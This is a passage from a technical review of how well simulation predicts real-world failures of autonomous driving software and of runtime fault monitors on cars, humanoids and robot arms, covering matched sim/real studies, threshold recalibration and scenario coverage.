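True positions may also have given the planner an obstacle's location before any sensor could have detected it, so the experiment alone does not separate the effect of sensor errors from that of a restricted view. But the simulated car had passed the course using its own simulated sensor, so errors in the real sensor are the most likely cause. The team found that the real system detected obstacles too late, while the simulated sensor supplied ideal data.

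For the end-to-end driver, the simulated images were the problem. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, they scored about 0.2 against real images, while mixed-reality images scored 0.8 to 0.9. The network had been trained only on real images, so the simulator's images were unlike its training data. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing did not help because it used the same rendered images.

Errors in the simulated car's motion were also large. When the team replayed identical steering commands, the simulated car turned left on a radius 45% smaller than the real car's, but its right turns matched the real car's much more closely. Such errors had little effect on the modular driver once it had the obstacles' positions, probably because its controller keeps correcting the steering as the car drifts from the planned path.

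An emergency stop offers much less opportunity for correction, because once the brakes are fully on, the car cannot brake any harder. The finding that sensing mattered more than motion therefore applies to steering around obstacles, and does not show that a braking monitor can be validated without accurate simulated brakes. The study's braking measurements do not settle this question, because the simulated car stopped in slightly less distance than the real one but also approached more slowly.

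Two of the six components hardly varied in this experiment. Motion-capture cameras measured the car's position to within a millimetre, and the same workstation ran the driving software in every setting. A car that relies on satellite positioning and an on-board computer could show further differences.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest using mixed reality to test monitors too, since it can reproduce crashes under controlled conditions. However, virtual obstacles match real ones less closely at greater distances. With two obstacles, the virtual and real outlines overlapped by 75% at 40 centimetres but only 29% at 160 centimetres. An obstacle that appears in the wrong place can distort the warning time, especially when the monitor should react from far away.

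### An earlier comparison with disturbed images

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), the first systematic comparison of this kind, found more agreement. The researchers drove a 1:16 model car around an 11-metre track and repeated the tests with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the car and its surroundings. They tested three neural networks, whose only task was to keep the car on the road. During the drive, they altered the networks' camera images with 19 effects, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. They also used a smaller set of adversarial patterns, computed specifically to mislead a network. In total, they ran 642 one-lap tests, half of them in simulation.

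The team scored the severity of each run by whether the car left the road, whether it recovered, and how early this happened. In 58% of the 285 pairs with ordinary disturbances, the simulated and real runs had the same severity. The real run was worse in 27% and the simulated run in 15%. Some of the agreement would arise by chance, because the car left the track for good in 53% of the simulated runs and 67% of the real ones. At these rates, randomly paired runs would have the same type of outcome about 45% of the time, although not always the same severity.

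In this experiment, simulated failures matched the real car's behavior more often than simulated passes did. Of the 197 simulated runs that failed under ordinary disturbances, roughly 180 also failed in reality. The figure is approximate because two of the published tables differ by a few runs. Of the 86 runs that passed in simulation, 25 failed in reality, which is more than a quarter.

The gap between simulated and real failures depended on the type of disturbance. With blurred images, the vehicle left the track for good in 36 of 75 simulated runs and 57 of 75 real runs. Changes in brightness, contrast and saturation also did more harm in reality. Noise and artificial weather produced almost the same number of severe failures in both environments. The computer added the disturbances to the camera image in both cases, so this comparison does not show whether the artificial fog resembles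 real fog.

Adversarial patterns had the opposite effect. The severity was the same in 20 of 36 pairs, and the simulated run was worse in the other 16. Stocco and colleagues suggest that variation and noise in real images weaken the attack. A monitor tested mainly on such attacks in simulation would therefore face too many hazards that do not occur on the physical car.

Differences in training data probably explain much of why the simulated failures were reliable in this study, while the end-to-end driver in the 2025 study had five spurious ones. Stocco and colleagues trained two versions of each network, one on simulated laps and one on real laps, so each version drove in the environment it was trained on. In the 2025 study, a network trained on real images drove in the simulator, where even undisturbed images differed from its training data. A disadvantage of separate training is that the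 simulated and real tests no longer use exactly the same driver.

### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Stocco and colleagues also compared the networks' driving on undisturbed laps. The steering commands had statistically indistinguishable distributions in simulation and reality, but the car's position on the road differed, and the real car drove a less smooth line. Small differences in the timing and effect of similar commands can build up over a lap. A developer who compared only the commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

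The networks' uncertainty, a common monitor signal, also differed between simulation and the real car. The team estimated it by running each network repeatedly on the same image, each time with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much the steering commands varied. Uncertainty was generally higher on the real car, by an amount that ranged from negligible for one network to large for another. A threshold set in simulation could therefore cause more false alarms on the road, and the necessary correction would depend on the network.

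The uncertainty signal was still useful for choosing which tests to repeat on the real car, even though its absolute level was wrong. Of the 86 runs that passed in simulation, 42 had above-median uncertainty, and these included 21 of the 25 that failed on the real car. A random selection of 42 runs would have included about 12 of those failures.

This selection missed four failures, and in all four the car left the track without recovering. They make up 19% of the 21 severe failures in tests that had passed in simulation, though the paper describes them as 5% of the executions. That miss rate may be acceptable for deciding which physical tests to run first, but it would be high for evidence that the remaining tests are unnecessary. Sixteen of the 25 failures also came from a single network, so the result may not hold as well for other networks.

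### When simulators and repeated runs disagree

A failure can also depend on the simulator. Stocco and colleagues cite work by Borg and others in which two simulators showed low agreement on the same tests. One remedy is to run each test in several simulators and keep only the failures they agree on. Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that this makes the detected failures more valid, meaning fewer are artefacts of one simulator.

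Keeping only the failures that appear in both simulators discards some real ones. If each simulator independently reproduces a real failure 70% of the time, both reproduce it only 49% of the time, so about half of the real failures would be lost. A tester who wants a clean set of hazards for measuring a detection rate may accept that loss, but a tester searching for unknown hazards should also examine failures that appear in only one simulator.

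Simulators may also agree because they share a simplification. For example, the modular driver would have passed the hard course in two simulators that both assumed ideal depth sensors. The mapping study warns that agreement between simulators does not show that they match physical outcomes. It describes one project that combined two simulators and checked their predictions against a digital twin of a small car, which is itself a simulation.

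The replay checks showed that even a single simulator does not always repeat a run exactly. This non-determinism makes the reality gap harder to measure, although it is not part of the gap. Physical runs also vary. For example, the modular driver passed the hard course four times and failed it four times. Even if a simulator reproduced this 50% failure rate perfectly, the outcomes of one simulated run and one real run would differ half the time.

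The 2021 comparison ran each disturbance once in simulation and once on the real car, so some of the 42% of pairs with different severity may reflect ordinary variation between runs rather than errors in the simulator. Repeating each test would separate the two, but this is expensive on a physical vehicle. Distinguishing a failure rate of 10% from one of 20% takes about 200 runs in each setting, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

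An industry tester told Song and colleagues that some critical failures on test vehicles occur only occasionally and are difficult to reproduce under identical conditions. Finding the cause can involve test teams, the owners of the affected system and suppliers, and the interviewees knew of no effective general solution. Such failures are hard to recreate in a simulator, so a set of simulated hazards may well leave them out.

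### Resemblance is easier to check than test results

Few studies report matched failure counts. The mapping study examined what researchers measured in 235 studies aimed at quantifying or reducing the reality gap. Some studies appear in more than one row.

| What the researchers measured | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or the output of perception software | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
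| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions or time to collision | 34 |
| Pass/fail results or how often a human had to take over (part of the row above) | 8 |

Studies therefore compare simulated and real images or paths much more often than they compare test results. Only three studies measured sensing, behaviour, dynamics and safety outcomes together, and even these may not trace a sensor error through the car's behaviour to a changed result. The mapping study could not determine how many studies do so. No study focused mainly on localisation, and only two modelled the timing of the computing hardware. The mapping study covers peer-reviewed publications since 2018, so it may omit comparisons made by companies.

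Researchers prefer to measure resemblance because they can compare simulated images with existing recordings, whereas comparing crash results requires a physical vehicle that may crash. But resemblance is a poor substitute for crash results. Stocco reports that, for networks that make simulated images look like photographs, common measures of similarity between individual images had weak or negligible correlation with how the driving software behaved, and several correlated in the wrong direction. An image can look more realistic overall while the lane marking that the driving software depends on becomes less accurate.

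The interviews suggest that industry practice is more selective. Practitioners judged a simulator by its purpose, so one good enough for testing path planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. They said reflections, materials, lighting and shadows are particularly hard to reproduce. They decided when testing was sufficient by combining requirements, measured performance, scenario coverage and engineering experience, but had no common criterion. Song and colleagues did not count how often companies compare simulated and real test results, and seven of the nine interviewees were the researchers' existing contacts. The interviews therefore can't establish whether the reasoning of these experienced testers is typical of the industry.

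The mapping study recommends reporting all four combinations of passing and failing in simulation and reality. A single agreement rate, such as 58%, doesn't show whether the disagreements are mostly tests that pass in simulation but fail on the real car, or the reverse.

### From model cars to full-size vehicles

Both matched driving studies used small cars, and experts disagree about how well these represent larger ones. *Teaching Autonomous Systems Hands-On* (2022), a paper on the F1TENTH racing platform, states that its small car represents the dynamics of a full-size vehicle well. The small car reaches about 60 km/h, and its tyres change with temperature and wear. *Simulation to Reality* (2025) cautions that a small car's dynamics may only approximate those of a full-size vehicle. *A Survey on Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) lists moving to full scale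 as one of three unsolved challenges. Only one of the 235 studies in the mapping examined whether a small vehicle is a suitable substitute.

The numbers from a 1:16 model do not carry over directly to a full-size car, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If both brake with the same deceleration, the model stops within the same number of car lengths as a full-size car travelling four times as fast. The model in the 2021 study reached 1.4 metres per second, which corresponds to 5.6 metres per second, or 20 km/h, at full size.

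Delays do not shrink in the same way. In 50 milliseconds, the model travels 7 centimetres, equivalent to 1.1 metres at full size, while the full-size car at the corresponding speed travels only 28 centimetres. Relative to its size, the model therefore travels four times as far during the same delay. Small cars may exaggerate timing problems and hide other kinds of problems, such as those caused by suspension and weight distribution. They also tend to carry lighter computers and sensors, as *Autonomous Driving Small-Scale Cars* (2024) points out, so sensing errors may differ as well.

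*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared vehicle dynamics in simulated stunt manoeuvres and in real ones performed with a steering robot. Measures of the path's shape carried over directly, but measures of how quickly the vehicle rotated did so only after correction for speed. On a curve of fixed radius, the rate of rotation rises in proportion to speed, and the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in simulation. A monitor whose rotation limit was set at the simulated speed could therefore fail to raise an alarm on the slower real vehicle. The simulated suspension also appeared too stiff. The chassis registered sharp sideways forces while the body barely rolled, which the paper describes as physically impossible.

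Sensing problems also cause failures on full-size cars. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) applied 72 disturbances to camera and laser data, first on recordings, then with hardware in the loop and finally on a full-size automated car. Some camera disturbances that had little effect on recorded data still caused unstable steering and failures on the road. Because the comparison used recordings rather than a simulator, it does not show how many simulated failures also occur on real vehicles. It does confirm that small errors in individual outputs can become failures on a full-size car once each command affects what the camera sees next.

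## Monitors built in simulation and tried on real machines

Matched driving tests show which hazards a monitor will face on a real machine, but not how well it will recognise them. Measuring that requires testing the monitor itself both in simulation and on hardware. The few teams that have done this worked mostly with laboratory robots, where a failed run may do less damage than a car crash.

### Ranking, threshold and order

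A monitor's score may still distinguish safe moments from dangerous ones on a real machine even when the threshold chosen in simulation no longer works. Suppose the score in simulation is 0.2 at safe moments and 0.8 at dangerous ones, and the threshold is 0.5. On the real machine, sensor noise adds 0.4 to every score, so safe moments score 0.6 and dangerous ones 1.2. The monitor would then raise an alarm constantly at the old threshold, but a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two. If the noise instead brought both scores to 0.6, no threshold could separate them.

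The AUROC measures only how well the score ranks dangerous moments above safe ones, while detection and false alarm rates also depend on the threshold. A developer can reset the threshold with a few real runs, but a score that no longer ranks correctly needs better sensors or new training data.

Simulation can still help someone choose between several monitors if it ranks them correctly, even if it gives the wrong rates for all of them.

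### A humanoid that learned normal movement in simulation

Munn and colleagues report the most encouraging result, from a monitor for a humanoid robot. A learned policy controls the robot, a Unitree G1, as it walks, dances or throws. The team recorded the robot's body-sensor readings while trained policies performed these tasks undisturbed in simulation. They then used the readings to train a neural network with a memory for past readings to compress its input through a narrow internal layer and reproduce it. As in SelfOracle, a poor reproduction suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

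For each sensor channel, the network outputs an expected value μ and a variance σ², which describes how much the channel normally varies. The monitor scores the actual reading o by the negative logarithm of its probability density under a bell curve with these values:

score = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (o − μ)² / (2σ²)

The second term grows with the deviation relative to the channel's standard deviation. A deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.5 when the standard deviation is 0.1, but 12.5 when it is 0.02.

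To set the thresholds, the team records normal runs and adds a margin of five standard deviations to the highest score on each channel. The monitor raises an alarm if any channel exceeds its threshold, if the average over all channels exceeds a separate threshold with a margin of three standard deviations, or if a reading leaves its usual range. Checking the channels individually improved detection more than any other design choice, because many faults appear in only a few channels.

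Half of the simulated runs for each task were normal. The team compared monitors at the threshold where 0.5% of normal runs, about ten of 2,048, trigger an alarm. At this threshold, the monitor detected 67% to 75% of the faulty runs, depending on the task, and 72% on average.

The thresholds for the real robot came from the three one-minute runs described earlier. With these thresholds, the monitor detected 56 of 63 anomalies (89%), including pushes, collisions, extra loads and motor failures. It raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs (6.7%), during a ten-minute run that the team had deliberately made difficult. Half of the longer normal runs took place the day after calibration, so the thresholds remained usable for at least a day.

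The higher detection rate on hardware could be due to differences between the tests rather than better performance in reality. The team chose which faults to stage on the robot, and that mix may have been easier to detect than the simulated one. The thresholds were also set by different rules, so the monitor may have been more sensitive on the robot. Its detection rate was 75% on the 27 runs long enough for a competing monitor that needs a longer history, so anomalies that ended a run quickly were apparently easier to detect than those that developed slowly.

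Fifteen normal runs are too few to confirm the 0.5% false alarm rate used in simulation. One false alarm in 15 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 32%. It doesn't refute the simulated rate, because at a true rate of 0.5%, 15 runs would produce at least one false alarm 7% of the time. By the zero-miss bound, confirming the rate would take about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. Those runs would also need a fixed length, since a ten-minute run has ten times as many opportunities for a false alarm as a one-minute run.

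The hardware test is much better evidence that the score still separates faulty from normal movement. The score raised an alarm in 56 of 63 faulty runs and only 1 of 15 normal ones, which would be very unlikely if it carried no information about real faults.

### A progress monitor that lost most of its accuracy

Wagh and colleagues tested a monitor on a robot arm, and it did much worse on hardware than in simulation. The arm performs several skills in a row, such as opening a drawer and then placing a bowl on a plate. A skill can stall because the previous one left the scene in an unfamiliar state, for example with the drawer still open. The monitor estimates the current skill's progress from camera images and raises an alarm when the estimate stops rising.

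In simulation, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.903 and caught 95% of stalls with a false alarm rate of 7%. On a real Franka arm, it caught 50% of failures with a false alarm rate of 26%. Its AUROC on the real arm was 0.625 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79) for new runs with known objects and 0.672 (0.51 to 0.83) for new objects. Wagh and colleagues conclude that 45 trials are too few to distinguish either value from chance, although the second interval just excludes 0.5.

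Resetting the threshold would not solve this problem, because the AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The team blames the weak result on the external camera, which often could not show a failed grasp or a dropped object. The arm could also complete its placing motion even without the object. The gripper's opening width would help reveal an empty gripper, but the team had not recorded it. They recommend adding sensors at the wrist and gripper.

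This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the camera's effect. The simulated arm ran small policies trained for one task each, while the real arm ran π0.5, a general vision-language-action model. In simulation the monitor had to recognise stalls, whereas the real failures included botched grasps in which the arm kept moving. The alarm rule also changed. On the real arm, the monitor raised an alarm if estimated progress had not reached 0.45 by a deadline midway through the skill. Any of these differences, as well as the move to a real arm, could have contributed to the fall from 95% to 50%.

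A leak in the test data nearly led to the opposite conclusion. The monitor first appeared almost perfect on the real arm because the team had fitted its learned part on runs with the same objects that they then used for scoring. They discarded this result and scored the monitor on runs or objects held out from the fitting, so the leak did not contribute to the weak score. The leak suggests that the learned part was fitted to some real recordings, although the paper describes the monitor as unchanged from simulation.

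### Monitors with real training data

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar detection rates in simulation and reality. The monitor uses a vision-language model to identify the current phase of a task and to recognise failures and completion from camera images. When it detects a failure, the robot starts a prepared recovery routine. In 40 simulated trials, two robot arms sorted tools and small parts, and the monitor detected 11 of 12 failures. In 40 real trials, two arms packed reels into a tote, and the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures. It triggered no unnecessary recovery in either setting.

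With so few failures, the difference between 92% and 83% could easily be chance. The study also compares two different tasks. The developers had trained the monitor on labelled examples of both, but only the real task, reel packing, appeared in the 25 hours of unlabelled recordings used for pre-training. The monitor was therefore better prepared for reel packing than for the simulated task, tool sorting. The result shows that the design can work in both settings, but not that a simulated detection rate predicts a real one.

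All 11 recovery attempts succeeded in simulation, compared with 13 of 15 on hardware. Overall, the robot detected and repaired 92% of the simulated failures but 72% of the real ones. This gap could also be due to chance. If it isn't, a developer who compared only detection rates would underestimate how much worse the robot does on hardware.

The table brings the three monitors together. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are available only where the papers give counts.

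| Monitor and machine | Use of real data | Detected in simulation | Detected on hardware | False alarms on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement monitor, humanoid | Three minutes, for thresholds only | 72% | 56 of 63 (78–95%) | 1 in 15 normal runs (0.2–32%) |
| Progress monitor, robot arm | New alarm rule, probably some fitting | 95% | 50%, in 45 trials overall | 26% |
| Camera monitor, two-armed packing cell | Training on the same task | 11 of 12 (62–99.8%) | 15 of 18 (59–96%) | 0 in 40 trials (0–9%) |

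Only the humanoid study clearly separated simulated training from real calibration. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same separation on a robot arm. Its monitor uses a small network to convert the internal activations of a vision-language-action model into a failure score. One version learned its score from simulated runs and took its thresholds from real runs with deliberate changes, such as extra objects or reworded instructions. Another used real runs for both.

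The team compared the versions by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. Averaged over a range of thresholds, the simulation-trained version had an F1 of 0.523 on the real robot, against 0.478 for the version trained on real runs. The simulation-trained version may have done better because it had more training data. The study lists 539 simulated training runs for this robot policy and 76 real ones.

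Even the better version had a low F1. A monitor that raised an alarm on every run would catch all failures, and its precision would equal the share of runs that fail, q, so its F1 would be 2q / (1 + q). For the study's real test runs with this policy, that F1 is 0.73, which corresponds to failures in about 58% of runs. A monitor that always raises an alarm can score higher than a more selective one because F1 does not count successful runs that correctly get no alarm.

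The study also reports an area under the curve of 0.410 for the simulation-trained version and 0.228 for the other. Rajaprakash and colleagues add up the area only over the false alarm rates that their thresholds reach, so a value below 0.5 does not necessarily mean that a score ranks failures worse than chance, as it normally would. For example, if the loosest threshold produces a false alarm rate of 60%, random alarms would have an area of 0.6² / 2 = 0.18, and a perfect ranking would have at most 0.6.

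The area can also change when the learned score stays the same. In another comparison on the real robot, it rose from 0.263 to 0.342 after the team added more varied runs to the calibration data. A higher F1 is therefore consistent with an area below 0.5. These figures support training a score in simulation when real runs are scarce, but they do not establish how well the score ranks real failures.

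### When simulation picks the wrong monitor

*MarMot* compared the same designs on a simulated car and on the small tape-following rover. Its own monitor checks the driving network for consistency by mirroring the camera image and running the network again. Mirroring turns a left bend into a right bend, so the steering command should have the same size and the opposite direction. If the network steers 10 degrees left on the original image but only 4 degrees right on the mirrored one, the score is the difference of 6 degrees. Other versions of the check adjust the contrast or brightness, which should leave the command almost unchanged.

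The researchers tested two kinds of hazard. External disturbances affected the images, through rain, fog, snow and darkness in the simulator and through camera filters on the rover. Internal faults came from driving networks deliberately trained badly, for example with wrong labels. The table shows the share of hazards each monitor detected, with a range where results differed between the rover's two circuits.

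| Monitor | External, simulated car | External, rover | Internal, simulated car | Internal, rover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle, strongest version | 100% | 9–10% | 79% | 0% |
| Mirror check | 54% | 35–65% | 43% | 100% |
| Contrast check | 17% | 4–6% | 88% | 77% |
| Disagreement of ten networks | 26% | 31–37% | 22% | 33–53% |

A developer who relied on the simulated results would probably have chosen SelfOracle, which uses image reconstruction. On the rover, it missed about 90% of the external disturbances and all the badly trained networks. The mirror check did much worse than SelfOracle in simulation but was the best of the four monitors on the rover. It also caught half of 18 physical disturbances, such as obstacles and a torch shone at the rover, while SelfOracle caught about a tenth.

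SelfOracle's AUROC for external disturbances also fell, from 0.90 in the simulator to 0.26 and 0.52 on the rover's two circuits, so a badly chosen threshold cannot explain all of its decline. The 0.26 probably understates its performance. On that circuit, recordings with a disturbance averaged 268 images and ordinary laps 363, which gave the ordinary laps more opportunities to produce a high peak. On the other circuit, the lengths were nearly equal and the AUROC was no better than chance.

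Several other differences between the tests could have contributed. The driving networks and disturbances differed, and the researchers trained each monitor again for the rover. The simulator test counted false alarms on an ordinary drive that was also in SelfOracle's training data. The rover drove on circuits absent from the training images, so even an undisturbed lap may have looked unfamiliar, which would make a disturbance stand out less. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the reality gap, but it does show that a ranking of designs can reverse between a simulated test and a physical one. A developer who chooses a monitor by its simulated results risks choosing one that performs worse than the alternatives on the physical machine.

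*ReAP* found more agreement between simulation and the real robot, again with monitors trained and calibrated separately for each setting. It scored each monitor by averaging two quantities: the share of successful runs without a false alarm, and the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting a missed failure as zero. ReAP's own monitor came first in all four simulated settings. On the real robot, it came first in two of three tasks and second in the other, folding cloth.

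The order of the other monitors was less stable. Seven monitors were tested both on real robots and in simulation with the same type of policy. SAFE-MLP, which reads the policy's internal activations, ranked fifth in simulation but second on average over the real tasks. RND, which detects unfamiliar inputs, fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation between simulation and reality, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is about 0.63. It falls to 0.41 without ReAP's own monitor, and with so few monitors neither value differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The real results are also uncertain because each task had 40 test runs, of which between 10 and 20 failed.

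In the humanoid study, the same monitor performed best in simulation and on hardware, but simulation did not predict how often one of the other monitors would raise false alarms on the real robot. Deep SVDD and Isolation Forest, two general-purpose anomaly detectors, both caught 34% of simulated faults at the same false alarm level. On the real robot, Deep SVDD caught 18 of 63 faults and Isolation Forest caught 16, but Deep SVDD raised false alarms in 9 of 15 normal runs, compared with 2 for Isolation Forest.

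In both the humanoid study and *ReAP*, the developers' own monitor ranked first, but they may have tuned it more carefully than its rivals, both in simulation and on hardware. Its first place is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The order of the rivals is less affected by this bias, and it was also less consistent.

### What a few real runs can correct

Recalibration on real data can stop the false alarms caused by a constant offset, but it also makes the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a joint sensor's readings normally stay within 0.06 of the monitor's prediction, so the monitor raises an alarm beyond that. On the real robot, the sensor always reads 0.05 too high, so normal deviations lie between −0.01 and 0.11. Recalibration raises the limit to 0.11, which stops the false alarms.

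The score uses the squared deviation, so the new limit applies in both directions. An upward fault still needs to shift the reading by only 0.06, from its usual 0.05 to 0.11, to reach the limit, while a downward fault must shift it by 0.16, from 0.05 to −0.11. This makes the recalibrated monitor much less sensitive to downward faults. Subtracting the offset from the readings would avoid this loss if the offset is constant.

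The number of calibration runs also limits what recalibration can achieve. Suppose the threshold is the highest score in n normal runs. If another normal run is statistically like the others, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of containing the highest score of all and so raising a false alarm. That chance is 25% for three runs and 12.5% for the seven laps that set the rover's thresholds. Reducing it to 0.5% this way would take 199 runs.

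Safety margins have to compensate for the difference. The humanoid monitor adds three or five standard deviations, and the rover's monitors add 10% to the highest score. Three or seven runs are too few to show whether such a margin is large enough. The usual formal guarantees for thresholds also assume that later runs resemble the calibration runs.

The threshold for the rover's mirror check was set from seven ordinary laps. The check then raised no false alarms in 30 further laps of the same circuit and three in 35 laps of another. When the researchers added camera filters mild enough for the rover to complete its laps safely, the check raised an alarm in 13 of 26 laps on the first circuit. The calibration laps gave no indication of this because they included only undisturbed driving.

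### Faults that become part of normal

Recalibration also treats any existing fault as normal. If a worn joint already shakes during the calibration runs, its threshold rises until the shaking no longer causes an alarm. The monitor may then miss further wear until it is severe. Recalibrating every month would make this more likely, because each new threshold would allow for the wear accumulated since the last one.

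The humanoid project found such a fault while installing its monitor, which flagged a wrist whose controller settings were too weak. No one had noticed the error before. A monitor calibrated on the robot in that state could have treated the weak wrist as normal. Munn and colleagues therefore call for calibration runs that someone has verified as normal, though a person watching the robot walk may also miss a weak wrist.

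Engineers can also correct the simulator instead of moving a threshold. In *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, Yu and Liu (2026) use a robot's real movements to infer up to 39 of the simulator's physical parameters, such as friction and mass. They separately handle the errors that remain even with the right parameters, which arise when the simulator omits some physical effect or the robot's sensors misjudge the terrain. They train the control policy further only when an anomaly suggests that it is about to fail.

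Yu and Liu tested their calibration method between simulators and on real robots. When a second simulator stands in for reality, the true settings are known, so researchers can check the inferred settings directly. But simulators can share a simplification, so the trials on real robots matter too. In one trial, a robot with a broken wheel axle drove over snow.

Correcting a simulator to reproduce a broken axle can improve a control policy, because the policy learns to cope with the fault. The same correction would worsen a monitor that learned normal movement from that simulator, because it would accept movement with a broken axle as normal and might no longer raise an alarm.

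One precaution is to run the machine with the simulation thresholds before recalibrating, as Munn and colleagues do for debugging. Engineers can trace each alarm to its cause, repair the real faults and only then record the calibration runs. They can also compare the two sets of thresholds channel by channel. If a channel's real threshold is far above its simulated one, the difference comes from either a harmless modelling error or a fault that recalibration would hide.

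## What a set of test scenarios covers

A monitor that performs well both in simulation and on a real machine has been tested only on the hazards that someone chose to simulate or stage. To extend the result to everything the machine may meet in use, developers rely on a coverage argument. This argument starts from the operational design domain (operating domain for short), the set of conditions in which the system has to work properly, such as certain types of road, weather and times of day.

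*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the version developed by PEGASUS, a research project on automated driving. Engineers define types of scenario with adjustable parameters and explore them in simulation, on test tracks and on the road. They then argue from the results that they have tested the system adequately across its operating domain. Applied to a monitor, the argument runs as follows:

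- Engineers can list every class of hazard that occurs in the operating domain.
- The tests include every class on the list.
- The monitor passes the tests in each class.
- The monitor will therefore work in the field.

*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operating domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so practical measures compare the tests with a list that engineers have written or computed. The tests can therefore cover 100% of that list even if it omits a hazard.

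### Where scenarios come from

The practitioners interviewed by Song and colleagues take their scenarios from regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and automatic generators. An expert list for a braking monitor might include a stationary car, a crossing pedestrian and a swerving cyclist. Such lists cover known causes of accidents well but leave out any scenario the experts did not think of.

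Parameter grids expand each entry into many variants. In the classification tree method, engineers divide each influence on the system into classes, such as dry, wet and icy roads, and build test cases by combining one class from each influence. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes the method as widespread in the car industry, but argues that tree structures are too limited for a complex operating domain and proposes a probabilistic model. Such a model can represent how often conditions occur together, whereas a plain grid gives snow in July the same weight as rain in November.

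Recorded traffic shows which conditions occur together and, if nobody selected the recordings, how often. However, it contains few serious hazards, and the interviewees doubted that existing scenario databases capture the variety of real traffic. Search algorithms produce many hazards by altering scenarios until the system fails, but one interviewee warned that critical scenarios made by optimisation or generative AI can be unrealistic. None of the nine interviewees reported an established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient.

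### How many combinations tests can reach

Suppose a braking scenario has ten parameters, such as the car's speed, the wetness of the road and the height of the sun, and each can take five values. This gives 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. If each simulated run takes a minute, running them all on 1,000 machines takes about a week. Adding five more such parameters increases that to 58 years.

Pairwise testing requires only that each pair of values from two different parameters occur together in at least one test. Ten parameters with five values each form 45 pairs of parameters, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 value pairs to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all.

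These tests would include a wet road with low sun, but perhaps not a wet road with low sun and a light grey lorry. The 40 tests contain at most 4,800 of the 15,000 combinations of three values, or 32%. A developer could truthfully report either that the tests cover 100% of value pairs or that they cover 0.0004% of full combinations.

Aviation has a stricter requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects the test data for a machine-learning component to cover its whole operating domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked out what this means for VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five quantities describe an encounter:

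| Quantity | Number of intervals or values |
|---|---|
| Difference in altitude | 100 |
| Own rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Other aircraft's rate of climb or descent | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 |

Together, these give 55,296,000 combinations. The team reduced them to 192,000 by keeping the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice. Existing simulation data with 1.97 million rows covered only 6,455 of the 192,000, or 3.36%, with an average of about 300 rows per covered combination.

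The team then used physics to exclude encounters that could not become dangerous. The aircraft's altitudes can converge by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53 feet per second, and a near miss means an altitude difference of less than 100 feet. So ten seconds before closest approach, only altitude differences up to about 633 feet matter. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2,001, or 2.62%. More than two-thirds of the combinations covered before these exclusions were harmless.

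Excluding encounters on physical grounds is easier to defend than excluding them as improbable. But 99.7% of the reduction came from the earlier simplifications, so even full coverage of the remaining combinations would not include a climbing or descending intruder. Removing encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also questionable, because wrong advice could turn one back towards the other. A test of a runtime monitor needs these harmless encounters anyway, since they are where false alarms occur.

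### Passing one test in a class

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once one data point falls in it. They describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, because a test can reach a faulty part of a system without the fault affecting the output.

Passing a single test is also weak evidence, because a monitor that misses 40% of the hazards in a class still passes one randomly chosen test 60% of the time. More tests help only if they represent the variety within the class.

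*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) examines this variety for driving models in the CARLA simulator, where benchmarks typically reuse training scenarios. It introduces 17 new scenario classes and 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an altered version, for example with an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven learned models had success rates that were on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. A rule-based driver with direct access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95% of the altered routes, so the tasks were generally solvable.

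In one new class of scenarios, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four best models had almost perfect scores on the familiar routes but scored zero on this class. One of them had a laser sensor as well as a camera. In another scenario, this model correctly recognised a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to continue at full speed.

These were tests of drivers, not monitors, but they show that the right classes depend on what a monitor measures. A wall with a road printed on it may be a different hazard from a plain wall for a monitor that uses camera images, but the two are the same for a time-to-collision rule with a working laser sensor. A scenario list made for one monitor may therefore be too coarse for another.

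### From class results to a field miss rate

Even if the list is complete and the miss rate in each class is known, the overall result depends on how often each class occurs:

field miss rate = sum over all classes of (share of real hazards × miss rate in that class)

A made-up braking monitor misses 2% of stationary cars, 5% of pedestrians stepping out between parked cars, and 40% of fallen cargo at night. The table gives the formula's result for three mixes of these hazards.

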